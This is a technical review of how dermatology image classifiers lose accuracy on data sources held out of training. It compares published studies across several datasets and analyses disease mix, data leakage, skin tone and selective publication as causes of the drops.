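Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, trained a network on HAM10000 and tested it without retraining on BCN20000, a set of images from Barcelona. The network started from random settings and learned partly by imitating the outputs of a pretrained one. Its accuracy over seven diagnoses fell from 81.7% on HAM10000 to 65.2% on BCN20000, and its sensitivity to melanoma fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

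The in-domain score of 81.7% is somewhat too high because it comes from a split by image. When Vaussenat and colleagues kept all images of a lesion on the same side of the split, accuracy was 79.5%, which reduces the gap from 16.5 points to 14.3. The in-domain melanoma sensitivity of 45.2% must also come from the split by image, because weighting the sensitivity for each diagnosis by its number of images gives exactly 81.7%.

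They also regrouped the images for two pretrained networks. EfficientNet-B0 fell from 89.9% to 85.0%, and ResNet-18 from 87.0% to 82.5%. In cross-validation, every image is tested once under either split and the training sets stay about the same size, so these drops measure leakage more cleanly than the corrected DermaMNIST split did. They did not run either pretrained network on the Barcelona test, so that test's result does not show how a more typical classifier would have done. Vaussenat and colleagues call their own model unfit to triage melanoma.

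Candela Córcoles, De Ramón Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *MEL-IA*, trained on BCN20000 and the MSK images from New York, and tested on HAM10000. Their model uses the patient's age, sex and lesion site as well as the image, and chooses among five diagnoses. Macro-F1 in the table is the F1 score averaged over the diagnoses. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of the model's positive calls that are correct.

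| Score | Cross-validation | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity, melanoma | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity, nevus | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity, basal cell carcinoma | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity, actinic keratosis | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Accuracy barely changed because the test images had a different mix of diagnoses. The cross-validation sets had about equal numbers of each of the five diagnoses. In HAM10000, nevi make up 69% of the images with one of those diagnoses, and they are the only diagnosis in the table on which the model improved. If the test used all the HAM10000 images with these five diagnoses, an accuracy of 0.84 implies a sensitivity of about 0.70 for benign keratosis, the fifth diagnosis. On that assumption, the average of the five sensitivities fell from 0.86 to about 0.65.

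The share of missed melanomas rose from 12% to 40%, which makes it hard to accept the conclusion by Candela Córcoles and colleagues that the model "generalizes reliably".

Their cross-validation scores are probably too high as well. The validation sets contained an average of 626 images of actinic keratosis, although the selected data had only 540. The extra images must be altered copies made before the split, and some of their originals were probably in the training set. Melanoma had enough images without such copies, but BCN20000 has more than three images per lesion. The study does not mention grouping images by lesion, so images of the same lesion may be in both the training and validation sets.

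The 2019 ISIC challenge showed that Barcelona's images are harder to classify overall. That could explain part of the fall in scores that Vaussenat and colleagues found, but it cannot easily explain a fall when the training and test sources are swapped. The challenge's best algorithms, which had trained on both sources, recognised melanomas from Barcelona about as often as those from Queensland, so Barcelona's melanomas were not especially hard for them.

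*Out-of-Distribution Performance Analysis of Skin Lesion Classifiers for dermoscopic images* (2025) trained four networks on public data to separate malignant from other lesions and tested them on private data. VGG did best on public test images, with an AUROC of 0.895. The abstract describes VGG's performance on the private datasets as balanced, but with marked drops in groups whose ages and diagnoses differed strongly from the training data. A classifier with an acceptable overall score can therefore still do badly on some groups. The abstract gives no figures for the private datasets.

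In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) were unusually careful with their in-domain data. They cut their ISIC set from 71,035 images to 35,884 by removing duplicates and repeated images of the same patient. They still found that switching to Derm7pt and PAD-UFES-20 for testing notably affected performance.

### Photographs: three tests from 2020 to 2022

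ModelDerm, a South Korean group's classifier for clinical photographs, appears in all three of these older tests, in different versions. The largest test is in *Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant skin neoplasms* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2020). They trained their version to recognize 178 diseases, using 1.1 million cropped pictures from Asan Medical Center in Seoul and from websites. They tested it on 10,426 biopsied cases from Severance Hospital, also in Seoul.

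The AUROC for malignancy was 0.863, against 0.896 in an earlier in-domain test. The drop is small, and the in-domain figure is uncertain because it comes from only 386 cases. The new test also covered 43 disorders instead of nine. Han and colleagues had excluded 816 cases because the pictures were poor or nobody could locate the lesion. Including those cases lowered the AUROC only to 0.861.

The classifier's performance dropped only slightly, but it still did worse than the doctors who had examined the patients. At its stricter threshold, it found 62.7% of the cancers, with a specificity of 90.0%. The doctors found 70.2% with their first diagnosis, with a specificity of 95.6%. Another 44 dermatologists, who saw only photographs of some of the cases, did about as well as the classifier.

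The results on DDI were much worse. Daneshjou and colleagues tested three classifiers on its 656 photographs of biopsied lesions, 171 of them malignant. All three had to separate malignant from benign lesions, and the scores are AUROCs:

| Classifier | Original test | All DDI images | Common diseases only | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
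| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Network trained on HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The third network's score fell from 0.92 to 0.67, losing about 60% of its advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5. Leaving out uncommon diseases recovered only part of the loss.

To compare light and dark skin, Daneshjou and colleagues matched the two groups as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and the date of the picture. ModelDerm found 20 of 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of 48 on dark skin, and DeepDerm found 34 and 11. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives 95% intervals for the same groups. On dark skin, the intervals for all three classifiers include 0.5, so none was clearly better than guessing.

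DDI was newer to some of the three classifiers than to others. The network trained on HAM10000 had been trained only on dermoscopic images, while DDI contains ordinary photographs, so both the image type and the source changed. DeepDerm's training data included images from the same Stanford sites as DDI, yet it scored lowest. Training on a hospital's images therefore did not prevent a low score on that hospital's harder cases, and DeepDerm's fall from 0.88 to 0.56 is not evidence about a held-out source.

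Daneshjou and colleagues also retrained DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network on some DDI images. The AUROCs for dark skin rose to 0.74 and 0.77, slightly above those for light skin, but these scores are in-domain because the test images also came from DDI.

The third test used pictures that patients had taken. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* (Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the same version of ModelDerm on 1,282 images that people had posted in a melanoma community on Reddit, and on three other collections. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's most probable diagnosis was correct.

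| Test source | Images | Diseases | AUROC for malignancy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three South Korean hospitals (SNU) | 2,201 | 133 | 0.969 | 54.5% |
| Edinburgh | 1,300 | 10 | 0.925 | 64.0% |
| Reddit | 1,282 | 62 | 0.800 | 39.2% |
| Remote consultations in Chile | 340 | 87 | Too few cancers | 46.5% |

Han and colleagues give no in-domain score, so a generalisation gap cannot be calculated from these results. The same classifier's AUROC varied by 0.17 depending on the outside source. The ranking of sources also depends on the metric. Edinburgh has the highest top-1 accuracy, perhaps because it contains only ten diseases, but SNU has a higher AUROC than Edinburgh.

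Poor photographs explain some of the low accuracy on Reddit. Top-1 accuracy was 43.2% on images that the software classified as adequate and 32.9% on the others. The AUROC on the adequate images was still only 0.810, so removing the poor ones would not have brought it near the hospitals' scores. The Reddit labels are also less certain, because they come from a vote among five specialists and usually not from a biopsy.

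### Four existing classifiers on MIDAS

Chiou and colleagues designed MIDAS to compare photographs and dermoscopic images of the same lesions. They tested four classifiers on only the biopsied lesions, keeping each classifier's original threshold. They report a decline for all four, although the scores they compare are of very different kinds.

ADAE, which detects melanoma in dermoscopic images, had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.857 in an earlier study. Its sensitivity stayed at 97%, but its specificity was only 13.1%. Of the 1,046 images, 97 showed melanomas, and ADAE flagged about 920. The AUROC or the sensitivity alone would suggest that little had changed.

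The HCI model, trained on HAM10000, classified at most 73% of the images in this test correctly. That is the highest share possible given its average sensitivity of 43.3% over the seven diagnoses and the numbers of images in the test. Its accuracy of 84.2%, an apparent improvement from 80.3%, therefore cannot be the share of images it classified correctly.

The figure makes sense if Chiou and colleagues treated each diagnosis as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged the seven accuracies. Every misclassified image then produces two wrong answers out of seven: the true diagnosis is missed and another is wrongly given. The share of images classified correctly is therefore

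1 − (7/2)(1 − 0.842) = 0.447

or about 45%, close to the average sensitivity. If the original 80.3% is an ordinary accuracy, the HCI model lost about 35 points.

ModelDerm's AUROC on MIDAS was 0.68, which Chiou and colleagues compare with the Severance result of 0.86. Both scores come from outside sources. The earlier ADAE score also comes from a separate validation study. For these two classifiers, the MIDAS results therefore show differences between outside sources, not a drop from in-domain performance.

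On MIDAS, DeepDerm's accuracy in sorting images into three broad groups was 43.3%, compared with 33% for guessing. The comparison figure of 72.1% comes from the 2017 network on which DeepDerm is modelled. As with DDI, an unfamiliar hospital cannot explain the low score, because 734 of the 796 MIDAS patients came from Stanford.

In the paired images, DeepDerm's sensitivity to malignant lesions varied with how the image was taken. It was 0.17 on photographs taken from 30 centimetres, 0.30 from 15 centimetres and 0.37 on dermoscopic images. On MIDAS, ModelDerm did somewhat better on darker skin than on light skin, the opposite of its result on DDI. Only 16.8% of the MIDAS patients had skin types III to VI, and few had the darkest types, so this result does not refute the one on DDI.

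### Brazilian phone pictures: PAD-UFES-20 and DermAI

Bezerra, dos Santos and colleagues, in *DermAI* (2026), describe a phone app that checks the quality of each picture as a doctor takes it. They used it to collect 3,401 images at a university hospital in Pernambuco, Brazil. They then trained five networks and two combinations of networks on PAD-UFES-20, repeated this with the DermAI images, and tested every model on both collections and on DDI. The models chose among six diagnoses. The average accuracies were:

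| Trained on | Tested on PAD-UFES-20 | Tested on DermAI | Tested on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | 74.6% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| DermAI | 71.8% | 80.4% | 41.5% |

The models trained on PAD-UFES-20 scored 16.7% on DDI, the same as random guessing among six diagnoses. The models trained on DermAI lost only 8.6 points when tested on PAD-UFES-20.

Reading down the columns is more informative because it keeps the test source fixed, much as Koh and colleagues recommend. On PAD-UFES-20, models that had never seen the source scored 2.8 points below those that had trained on it. On DermAI, the difference was 30.6 points. The number of images is unlikely to explain why the gap was larger on DermAI, since PAD-UFES-20 has 2,298 images and DermAI has about 2,440 in the same six categories if benign keratosis counts as seborrheic keratosis.

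Bezerra and colleagues credit the controlled way doctors took the DermAI pictures. But when they removed low-quality images from PAD-UFES-20 and retrained, average accuracy on DermAI rose only from 49.8% to 52.0%. Picture quality in training therefore explains at most a small part of the result, unless the filter missed most of the quality problems. Differences in disease mix could also matter.

The in-domain scores are less reliable than they appear in the table. Bezerra and colleagues do not say whether they kept all of each patient's pictures on the same side of the split. The PAD-UFES-20 test set, a tenth of the dataset, has only about 230 images, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 points. The DermAI collection has 30 melanomas, far too few to measure how well any of these models detects melanoma.

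### The scores together

The table separates in-domain scores from earlier scores on other outside sources. The last column shows which classifiers had already trained on images from the test institution.

| Study | Training source | Test source | Task and metric | In-domain score | Score on the test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaussenat and colleagues | HAM10000 | BCN20000 | Seven diagnoses, accuracy | 81.7% (79.5% split by lesion) | 65.2% |
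| | | | Melanoma, sensitivity | 45.2% | 18.6% |
| Candela Córcoles and colleagues | BCN20000 and MSK | HAM10000 | Five diagnoses, accuracy | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| | | | Melanoma, sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| *Out-of-Distribution Performance Analysis of Skin Lesion Classifiers for dermoscopic images* | Public datasets | Private datasets | Malignancy, AUROC | 0.895 | No figure in the abstract |
| Han and colleagues (2020) | Asan Medical Center and websites | Severance Hospital | Malignancy, AUROC | 0.896 | 0.863 |
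| Daneshjou and colleagues, ModelDerm | White and Asian patients, mostly photographs | DDI | Malignancy, AUROC | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 |
| Same study, HAM10000 network | HAM10000 | DDI | Malignancy, AUROC | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Same study, DeepDerm | ISIC, Stanford, Edinburgh and the web | DDI | Malignancy, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.56 (institution already seen) |
| Han and colleagues (2022) | Hospital and web images | SNU; Edinburgh; Reddit | Malignancy, AUROC | None | 0.969; 0.925; 0.800 |
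| Chiou and colleagues, ADAE | ISIC challenge data | MIDAS | Melanoma, AUROC | None (0.857 on another outside source) | 0.82 |
| Same study, HCI model | HAM10000 | MIDAS | Seven diagnoses, accuracy | 80.3% | About 45%, recalculated from 84.2% |
| Same study, ModelDerm | Largely South Korean photographs | MIDAS | Malignancy, AUROC | None (0.86 at Severance) | 0.68 |
| Same study, DeepDerm | ISIC, Stanford and Edinburgh | MIDAS | Three groups, accuracy | 72.1%, from a similar network | 43.3% (institution already seen) |
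| Bezerra and colleagues | PAD-UFES-20 | DermAI; DDI | Six diagnoses, accuracy | 74.6% | 49.8%; 16.7% |
| | DermAI | PAD-UFES-20; DDI | Six diagnoses, accuracy | 80.4% | 71.8%; 41.5% |

The classifiers from 2020 to 2022 are now outdated. The 2026 studies still found drops in performance on sources held out of training, but they tested fairly small networks rather than the large foundation models of the past two years, so they cannot show how much performance the best current models lose.

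### Why some classifiers lost little

Training on images from many sources may help classifiers on new ones. ModelDerm was trained on images from many websites as well as a hospital, and ADAE on a collection from several institutions. Chiou and colleagues point out that the other three classifiers in their test were trained mainly on images from one to three institutions. But ModelDerm did poorly on DDI and MIDAS despite its broad training data, and DeepDerm, which was trained on five datasets, did worst on DDI. None of these studies isolated the effect, which would require training on the same number of images from few and from many sources and comparing the results on one test set.

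Similarity between the sources fits the results better. Asan and Severance are both large hospitals in Seoul. PAD-UFES-20 and DermAI both consist of phone pictures from Brazil, and the emergency-department study that lost less than two points stayed within South Korea. Similarity is hard to judge in advance, though. PAD-UFES-20 and DermAI look equally similar whichever one a model is trained on, yet the models transferred well in only one direction.

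ModelDerm did well at Severance and badly on DDI, possibly because the doctors chose to biopsy different kinds of lesions. The Severance cases include 1,501 epidermal cysts and 636 warts, which may be easier to tell from cancer than the ambiguous lesions in DDI. The need for a biopsy does not explain the difference, since both datasets consist entirely of biopsied lesions.

Some of the small drops occurred on easy tasks, such as the emergency-department network's choice among three diseases. If a classifier scores near the maximum on both sources, the two scores can't differ by much.

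A small drop in accuracy may mean that some test images were also in the training set. This is most likely for EnsembleSkinNet, whose accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on images of unknown origin. Overlap is unlikely at Severance, because the test images came from the hospital's own records and the training images came from another hospital and from websites.

Finally, a small drop in accuracy can hide failures on important diagnoses. The accuracy of both MEL-IA and the HCI model seemed stable despite such failures.

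### Why the gaps cannot be averaged

Averaging the table's rows would not give the typical drop, even after leaving out rows without an in-domain score, because a fall of 0.10 in AUROC is not equivalent to a fall of 10 points in accuracy. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but an accuracy of only 17% among six equally likely diagnoses.

Scores would still be hard to compare if every study reported accuracy, because accuracy depends on the mix of diseases at each hospital. If the HAM10000 network of Vaussenat and colleagues kept the same sensitivity for each disease at a new hospital with equal numbers of all seven diagnoses, its accuracy would fall from 81.7% to 59.0%, the average of its seven sensitivities. This drop of almost 23 points, due entirely to the disease mix, would be larger than the one they measured in Barcelona. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition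 distribution differences* (2024) examines this effect in cases from Stanford.

The starting points differ too, because leakage inflates some in-domain scores and several classifiers have no in-domain score. DDI supplies five of the drops and ModelDerm appears in four of the studies, so the rows are not independent. If DDI is unusually hard, it lowers every average in which it appears several times.

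*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled 18 studies and found an overall AUROC of about 0.88, but substantially lower performance in community and smartphone settings. The pooled figure reflects the mix of settings studied, so a clinic that relies on phone pictures should expect lower performance.

ModelDerm's results show that an average score can be a poor guide to performance at the next hospital. Its AUROCs for malignancy on six outside sources are 0.863, 0.65, 0.68, 0.969, 0.925 and 0.800, with a mean of 0.81. The prediction formula for a new source gives a 95% interval from 0.46 to above 1, which covers the whole range from chance (0.5) to a perfect score (1). The calculation is only illustrative because the six scores come from different versions of the classifier.

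### Which results reach publication

The table contains only published tests. Suppose that accuracy falls by 10 points on average at a new hospital, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that researchers publish only the half of their tests with the smaller drops. The average published drop would be 3.6 points. Adding more published studies would not correct this, because the tests with the larger drops would still be missing.

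Han and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most failed prospective studies probably go unreported. Developers have an obvious reason to publish a test that their classifier passed. ModelDerm's AUROC for malignancy was between 0.80 and 0.97 in the studies led by its developers, and 0.65 and 0.68 in the two led by researchers at Stanford (Han was a co-author of the second). This gap is consistent with selective publication but doesn't prove it, because the patients and pictures also differed.

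People who build a new dataset, by contrast, have a reason to show that existing classifiers fail on it, since failure is an argument for using the dataset and makes the paper more interesting. DDI, MIDAS and DermAI all come with such results.

Selection can happen within a study too, when researchers have several test sets and metrics and choose among them after seeing the scores. Han and colleagues state that they did not have an analysis plan in advance for the Severance study. Researchers can prevent such selection by naming the classifier, outside sources, threshold and main metric before the test, then publishing the result whatever it is.

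## Why accuracy falls on a new source

A classifier's accuracy can fall at a new hospital because the hospital sees more of the diseases the classifier was never good at. The hospital's cases may also be harder for anyone to diagnose, or the classifier may do worse on cases that are no harder than before. In the most detailed study of this question for skin images, disease mix accounts for between a third and all of the drop, depending on the direction of the calculation. Some researchers argue that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone, but the evidence is too weak to rank the two.

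### Accuracy as a weighted average

Overall accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracies on the individual diseases, weighted by how common each disease is:

A = Σ w_d a_d

A classifier's overall accuracy at a source depends on how common each disease is there, as well as on how often the classifier gets each disease right. Suppose it is right on 90% of tumours and 60% of infections at both a hospital and a clinic. At the hospital, where 80% of cases are tumours and 20% are infections, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. At the clinic, where 40% are tumours and 60% are infections, it is 72%. The 12-point fall is due to the different mix of diseases, not the clinic's cameras.

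Usually the accuracies change as well. Suppose the clinic's pictures are also harder for the classifier, which gets only 85% of the tumours and 40% of the infections right there:

| | Hospital's mix (80/20) | Clinic's mix (40/60) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's accuracies (90% and 60%) | 84% | 72% |
| Clinic's accuracies (85% and 40%) | 76% | 58% |

Accuracy falls by 26 points, from 84% to 58%. If the mix of conditions is changed first and then the accuracy on each condition, the mix accounts for 12 points of the drop and the accuracies for 14. In the opposite order, the mix accounts for 18 points and the accuracies for 8. Both calculations are correct. The mix accounts for more in the second because the classifier lost the most accuracy on infections, which are more common at the clinic.

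One solution is to average over the possible orders, which gives 15 points for the mix and 11 for the accuracies. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) does this for any number of shifts, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) point out in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that two sources can be compared only on the kinds of case that both contain. Their method therefore compares accuracy on shared kinds of case and puts the effect of rare or unseen kinds in a separate term. Researchers can define a "kind of case" by the image or by the diagnosis, and the choice affects the result. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in performance into a part due to changes in the inputs, p(x), and a part due to changes in the outcomes given the inputs, p(y|x). A change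 in disease mix alone can contribute to both parts.

### The Google and Stanford study

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google classifier on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Doctors at the clinics, most of which provided primary care, had sent the cases to Stanford dermatologists for remote advice between 2015 and 2021. Google had trained the classifier on 41,290 other cases. The classifier uses up to six photographs and 25 facts about the patient to rank 419 conditions.

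Three dermatologists independently listed the likely diagnoses for each case, and the researchers combined their lists into a reference diagnosis. Top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis was among the classifier's first three answers. The researchers scored the Stanford dermatologists' assessments the same way. After exclusions, 2,250 cases remained.

The development data had more acne, eczema, psoriasis, moles and contact dermatitis, while the Stanford cases had more infections, such as shingles and ringworm. Rikhye and colleagues therefore also drew 500 cases of each photograph type so that the disease mix matched the development data:

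| Top-3 accuracy | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, original mix | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| Stanford dermatologists, original mix | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Classifier, development mix | 83.6% | 79.1% |
| Stanford dermatologists, development mix | 77.3% | 88.9% |

On 1,000 development cases kept out of training, the classifier had scored 82.6%. Matching the disease mix therefore removed the whole gap for clinicians' photographs and most of it for patients'. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, a 2024 preprint, describes disease mix in its abstract as the "main source of errors" on the new data, ahead of demographics and how the pictures were taken.

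### Is disease mix the main cause?

The preprint's supplement also reports the reverse calculation, in which resampling the development cases to match Stanford's disease mix lowered accuracy only from 82.6% to 78.9%. If disease mix were the main cause of the drop at Stanford, accuracy should have fallen most of the way to Stanford's level.

| | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
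| Gap between development and Stanford cases | 9.0 points | 11.9 points |
| Effect of giving Stanford cases the development mix | 10.0 points (111% of the gap) | 8.4 points (71%) |
| Effect of giving development cases Stanford's mix | 3.7 points (41%) | 3.7 points (31%) |

The two directions differ as they did in the tumour and infection example, probably because the classifier lost the most accuracy on the diseases that are more common at Stanford. Averaged over the two directions, disease mix accounts for about three quarters of the gap for clinicians' photographs and half for patients' photographs.

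Diseases missing from the development data could also explain the difference. Suppose 10% of a new hospital's cases have a disease that the development set lacks, and the classifier always gets it wrong. If its accuracy on the other cases stays at 84%, its overall accuracy is 75.6%. Removing the cases with the new disease brings accuracy back to 84%, so by this method the whole gap is due to disease mix. Resampling the development cases cannot add the missing disease, so by that method none of the gap is due to disease mix. The Google classifier can name 419 conditions, but its training cases covered only 204 as the main diagnosis.

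Matching may also have been too coarse. When Rikhye and colleagues resampled the development data for training, they matched 11 broad categories. One of these, neoplasms, includes warts, moles, skin tags and melanoma. If they used the same categories for the test, the mix of conditions within each category could still have differed.

The figures are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the classifier's matched score on clinicians' photographs runs from 78.7% to 87.8%. The development score is reported as 82.6%, with an interval of 81.9% to 91.6%. That interval is too lopsided for 1,000 cases, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. If the correct score were the midpoint of that interval, about 86.8%, disease mix would account for 60% to 76% of the gap for clinicians' photographs.

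The published version has the same two development scores, now in the main text. Its abstract no longer calls disease mix the main source of errors, and its discussion says only that differences in mix "contribute to the generalisation gap". The data support this weaker claim, but Dolphin and Knowles (2026) still repeat the stronger one in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, citing the study as having identified disease mix as the "primary source of generalisation error".

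### Harder cases or a worse classifier

Dermatologists' accuracy on the same cases helps indicate how hard the cases are. If dermatologists and the classifier are both ten percentage points less accurate at a new hospital, its cases are probably harder. If only the classifier's accuracy falls, the classifier is more likely to be the problem.

Who takes the picture may affect the classifier's accuracy. The classifier did about equally well on clinicians' and patients' photographs, even though the patients' cases were apparently easier, since the dermatologists did 8.6 points better on them. The difference between the classifier and the dermatologists is clearest for cases on which all three panel dermatologists agreed. On these, according to the preprint, the classifier scored 82% on clinicians' photographs and 72% on patients', while the Stanford dermatologists scored 92% and 95%.

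Matching the disease mix changed the dermatologists' scores by less than two points, so the matched cases were not just easier overall. This supports the view that the classifier was less accurate on particular diseases. On patients' photographs, the classifier still scored almost ten points below the dermatologists after matching, so the disease mix does not explain all of its weaker performance there.

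Rikhye and colleagues do not report how dermatologists did on the development cases, so readers cannot tell how much of the classifier's drop in accuracy on the Stanford cases came from those cases being harder. Doctors' scores are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because doctors can share the classifier's weaknesses, for example if both have seen few cases on dark skin. In this study, the reference diagnosis came from other dermatologists, so a doctor's score measures agreement with them and not with a biopsy.

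### What recalibration and retraining recovered

Rikhye and colleagues also tried to close the gap, using up to a fifth of the Stanford cases to change the classifier and the rest to test it. Recalibration adjusted the classifier's scores to the new disease mix. The classifier divides each score by a number called a temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. The researchers fitted a separate temperature for each category, which can move a condition into or out of the top three. A single temperature for all conditions would leave their order unchanged, so it could not affect top-3 accuracy.

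| Change to the classifier | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibration only | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retraining on development cases resampled to Stanford's mix | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retraining with randomly chosen Stanford cases added | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retraining with Stanford cases added, mostly of conditions rare in development | 83.7% | 80.2% |
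| The same, plus recalibration | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| Retraining only the last layer, with the same kind of added cases | 84.8% | 83.4% |
| The same, plus recalibration | 85.9% | 84.2% |

Comparing the two ways of choosing Stanford cases gives better evidence about the cause than the resampled test scores do. Both methods added pictures from Stanford's clinics. Random cases raised accuracy on clinicians' photographs by 1.6 points, while cases of rarer conditions raised it by 11.1. If unfamiliar cameras or lighting had been the main problem, random cases should have helped more. The result is less clear for patients' photographs, where the gains were 7.4 and 10.5 points and the intervals overlap widely.

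Retraining only the last layer worked as well as retraining the whole network. The earlier layers had apparently already learned features useful for the rarer conditions, but the last layer had not learned to connect them to the right diagnoses.

Rikhye and colleagues say that the gains from recalibration and from resampling the development data came solely from information about the disease mix. But according to their methods section, they fitted the temperatures on a fifth of the Stanford cases, which requires the classifier's scores and the correct diagnoses for those cases, so recalibration could also have corrected errors unrelated to the disease mix. The results for versions retrained or recalibrated with Stanford cases are in-domain and don't predict accuracy at another hospital.

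### When everything changes together

Matching the disease mix corrects only one difference between sources. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) took a classifier trained on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in top-3 accuracy between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 points.

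They looked for the source of the change in three steps:

1. They compared the patients' age and sex. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40.
2. They weighted the cases so that age and sex matched, then compared how common each condition was. Three of the 27 categories still differed significantly.
3. They weighted the cases so that age, sex and diagnosis all matched, then compared what the classifier extracted from the images. The images still differed.

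The images still differed after the third step, so correcting the disease mix would remove only part of the shift. Some of the remaining difference may come from factors unrelated to how the diseases look, such as the number of pictures per case. Older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, had a median of three pictures per case in the US and five in Colombia.

The method in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) identifies whether the disease mix has changed, the images have changed, or both. It was tested on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, so its reliability on skin images is unknown.

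### Unfamiliar diseases against skin tone

Kunwor et al. asked whether unfamiliar diseases or skin tone causes more of the drop in accuracy. They compared a network trained on the skin cancer images of HAM10000 and ISIC 2019 with three networks pretrained on broader data: the dermatology foundation models DermLIP and MONET, and the general-purpose vision model DINOv3.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's features for each dataset, without retraining the networks themselves. They used 70% of the patients for training and the rest for testing. They used SCIN to test unfamiliar diseases, grouped into seven categories such as inflammatory and infectious, and DDI to compare skin tones, with only two classes, malignant and benign. The "skin-tone gap" is the highest score among three skin-tone groups minus the lowest.

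| Network | In-domain balanced accuracy | SCIN balanced accuracy | Drop | Skin-tone gap on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on skin cancer images | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Kunwor et al. conclude that "distribution shift dominates across all evaluated models". Their figures support this for the first network and, less strongly, for MONET. But the effects of distribution shift and skin tone are almost equal for DermLIP, and the skin-tone gap is larger for DINOv3.

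The sources use different label sets, so guessing would score about 0.13 on the eight in-domain diagnoses, 0.14 on SCIN's seven categories and 0.50 on DDI's two classes. A gap of 0.14 on DDI is therefore 28% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. On the same scale, the drop on SCIN is 49% for the first network but about 20% for DermLIP. Kunwor et al. acknowledge that they did not adjust the accuracies for chance.

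They checked whether the first network's low score was just a result of the new labels. For each image, they found the ten images with the most similar features, took the share that had the same label, and subtracted the share expected by chance. The first network scored 0.42 in-domain but 0.06 on SCIN, where DermLIP scored 0.23. The first network's features therefore carried little information about SCIN's categories, whichever classifier used them.

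This still does not isolate the effect of disease, because the first network was trained on dermoscopic images, while SCIN consists of phone pictures taken by internet users, with less certain diagnoses. The drop reflects both new diseases and new kinds of pictures. It is not an effect of disease mix in the sense of the formula above, because balanced accuracy gives every category the same weight.

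The in-domain score of 0.62 may also be too high. ISIC 2019 already includes HAM10000 images, so the pooled data contain many images twice, and some of these could be in both the training and test sets.

Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. The gap between the best and worst of three scores is almost always above zero, even if skin tone makes no difference. If about a quarter of the images are malignant, as in DDI as a whole, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.11 in groups this small. The observed gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 are compatible with no effect of skin tone, but also with a large one. The middle group, skin types III and IV, was not matched to the others by diagnosis, so the comparison does not fully control for disease either.

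The networks' features were frozen for this test. Retraining the whole network might recover much of the drop on SCIN, so the result measures the features rather than the best that each network could do. But training a new classifier on SCIN's labels made the test easier than real use, because the original skin cancer classifier has no output for eczema or most of the other diseases in SCIN and would get nearly all of those cases wrong.

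The study gives good evidence that a network trained narrowly on skin cancer transfers poorly to other diseases and ordinary photographs, but it does not show that skin tone matters less.

### Evidence that skin tone matters

The best-controlled evidence comes from DDI, on which three older classifiers did worse on dark skin than on light. Dermatologists' ratings of picture quality did not differ significantly between the two groups. A difference in disease mix is also unlikely to explain the gap, because Daneshjou and colleagues matched the groups by diagnosis.

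Rare diseases seem to explain part of the gap between light and dark skin. When Daneshjou and colleagues kept only common diseases in the earlier version of the study, ModelDerm's gap disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin. DeepDerm still scored 0.64 on light skin and 0.55 on dark skin, and the network trained on HAM10000 scored 0.75 and 0.63. The confidence intervals overlap, but DeepDerm also detected 71% of the common cancers on light skin and only 31% on dark skin, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). ModelDerm may have done equally well on both because its training data had a wider range of skin tones than the data used for the other two.

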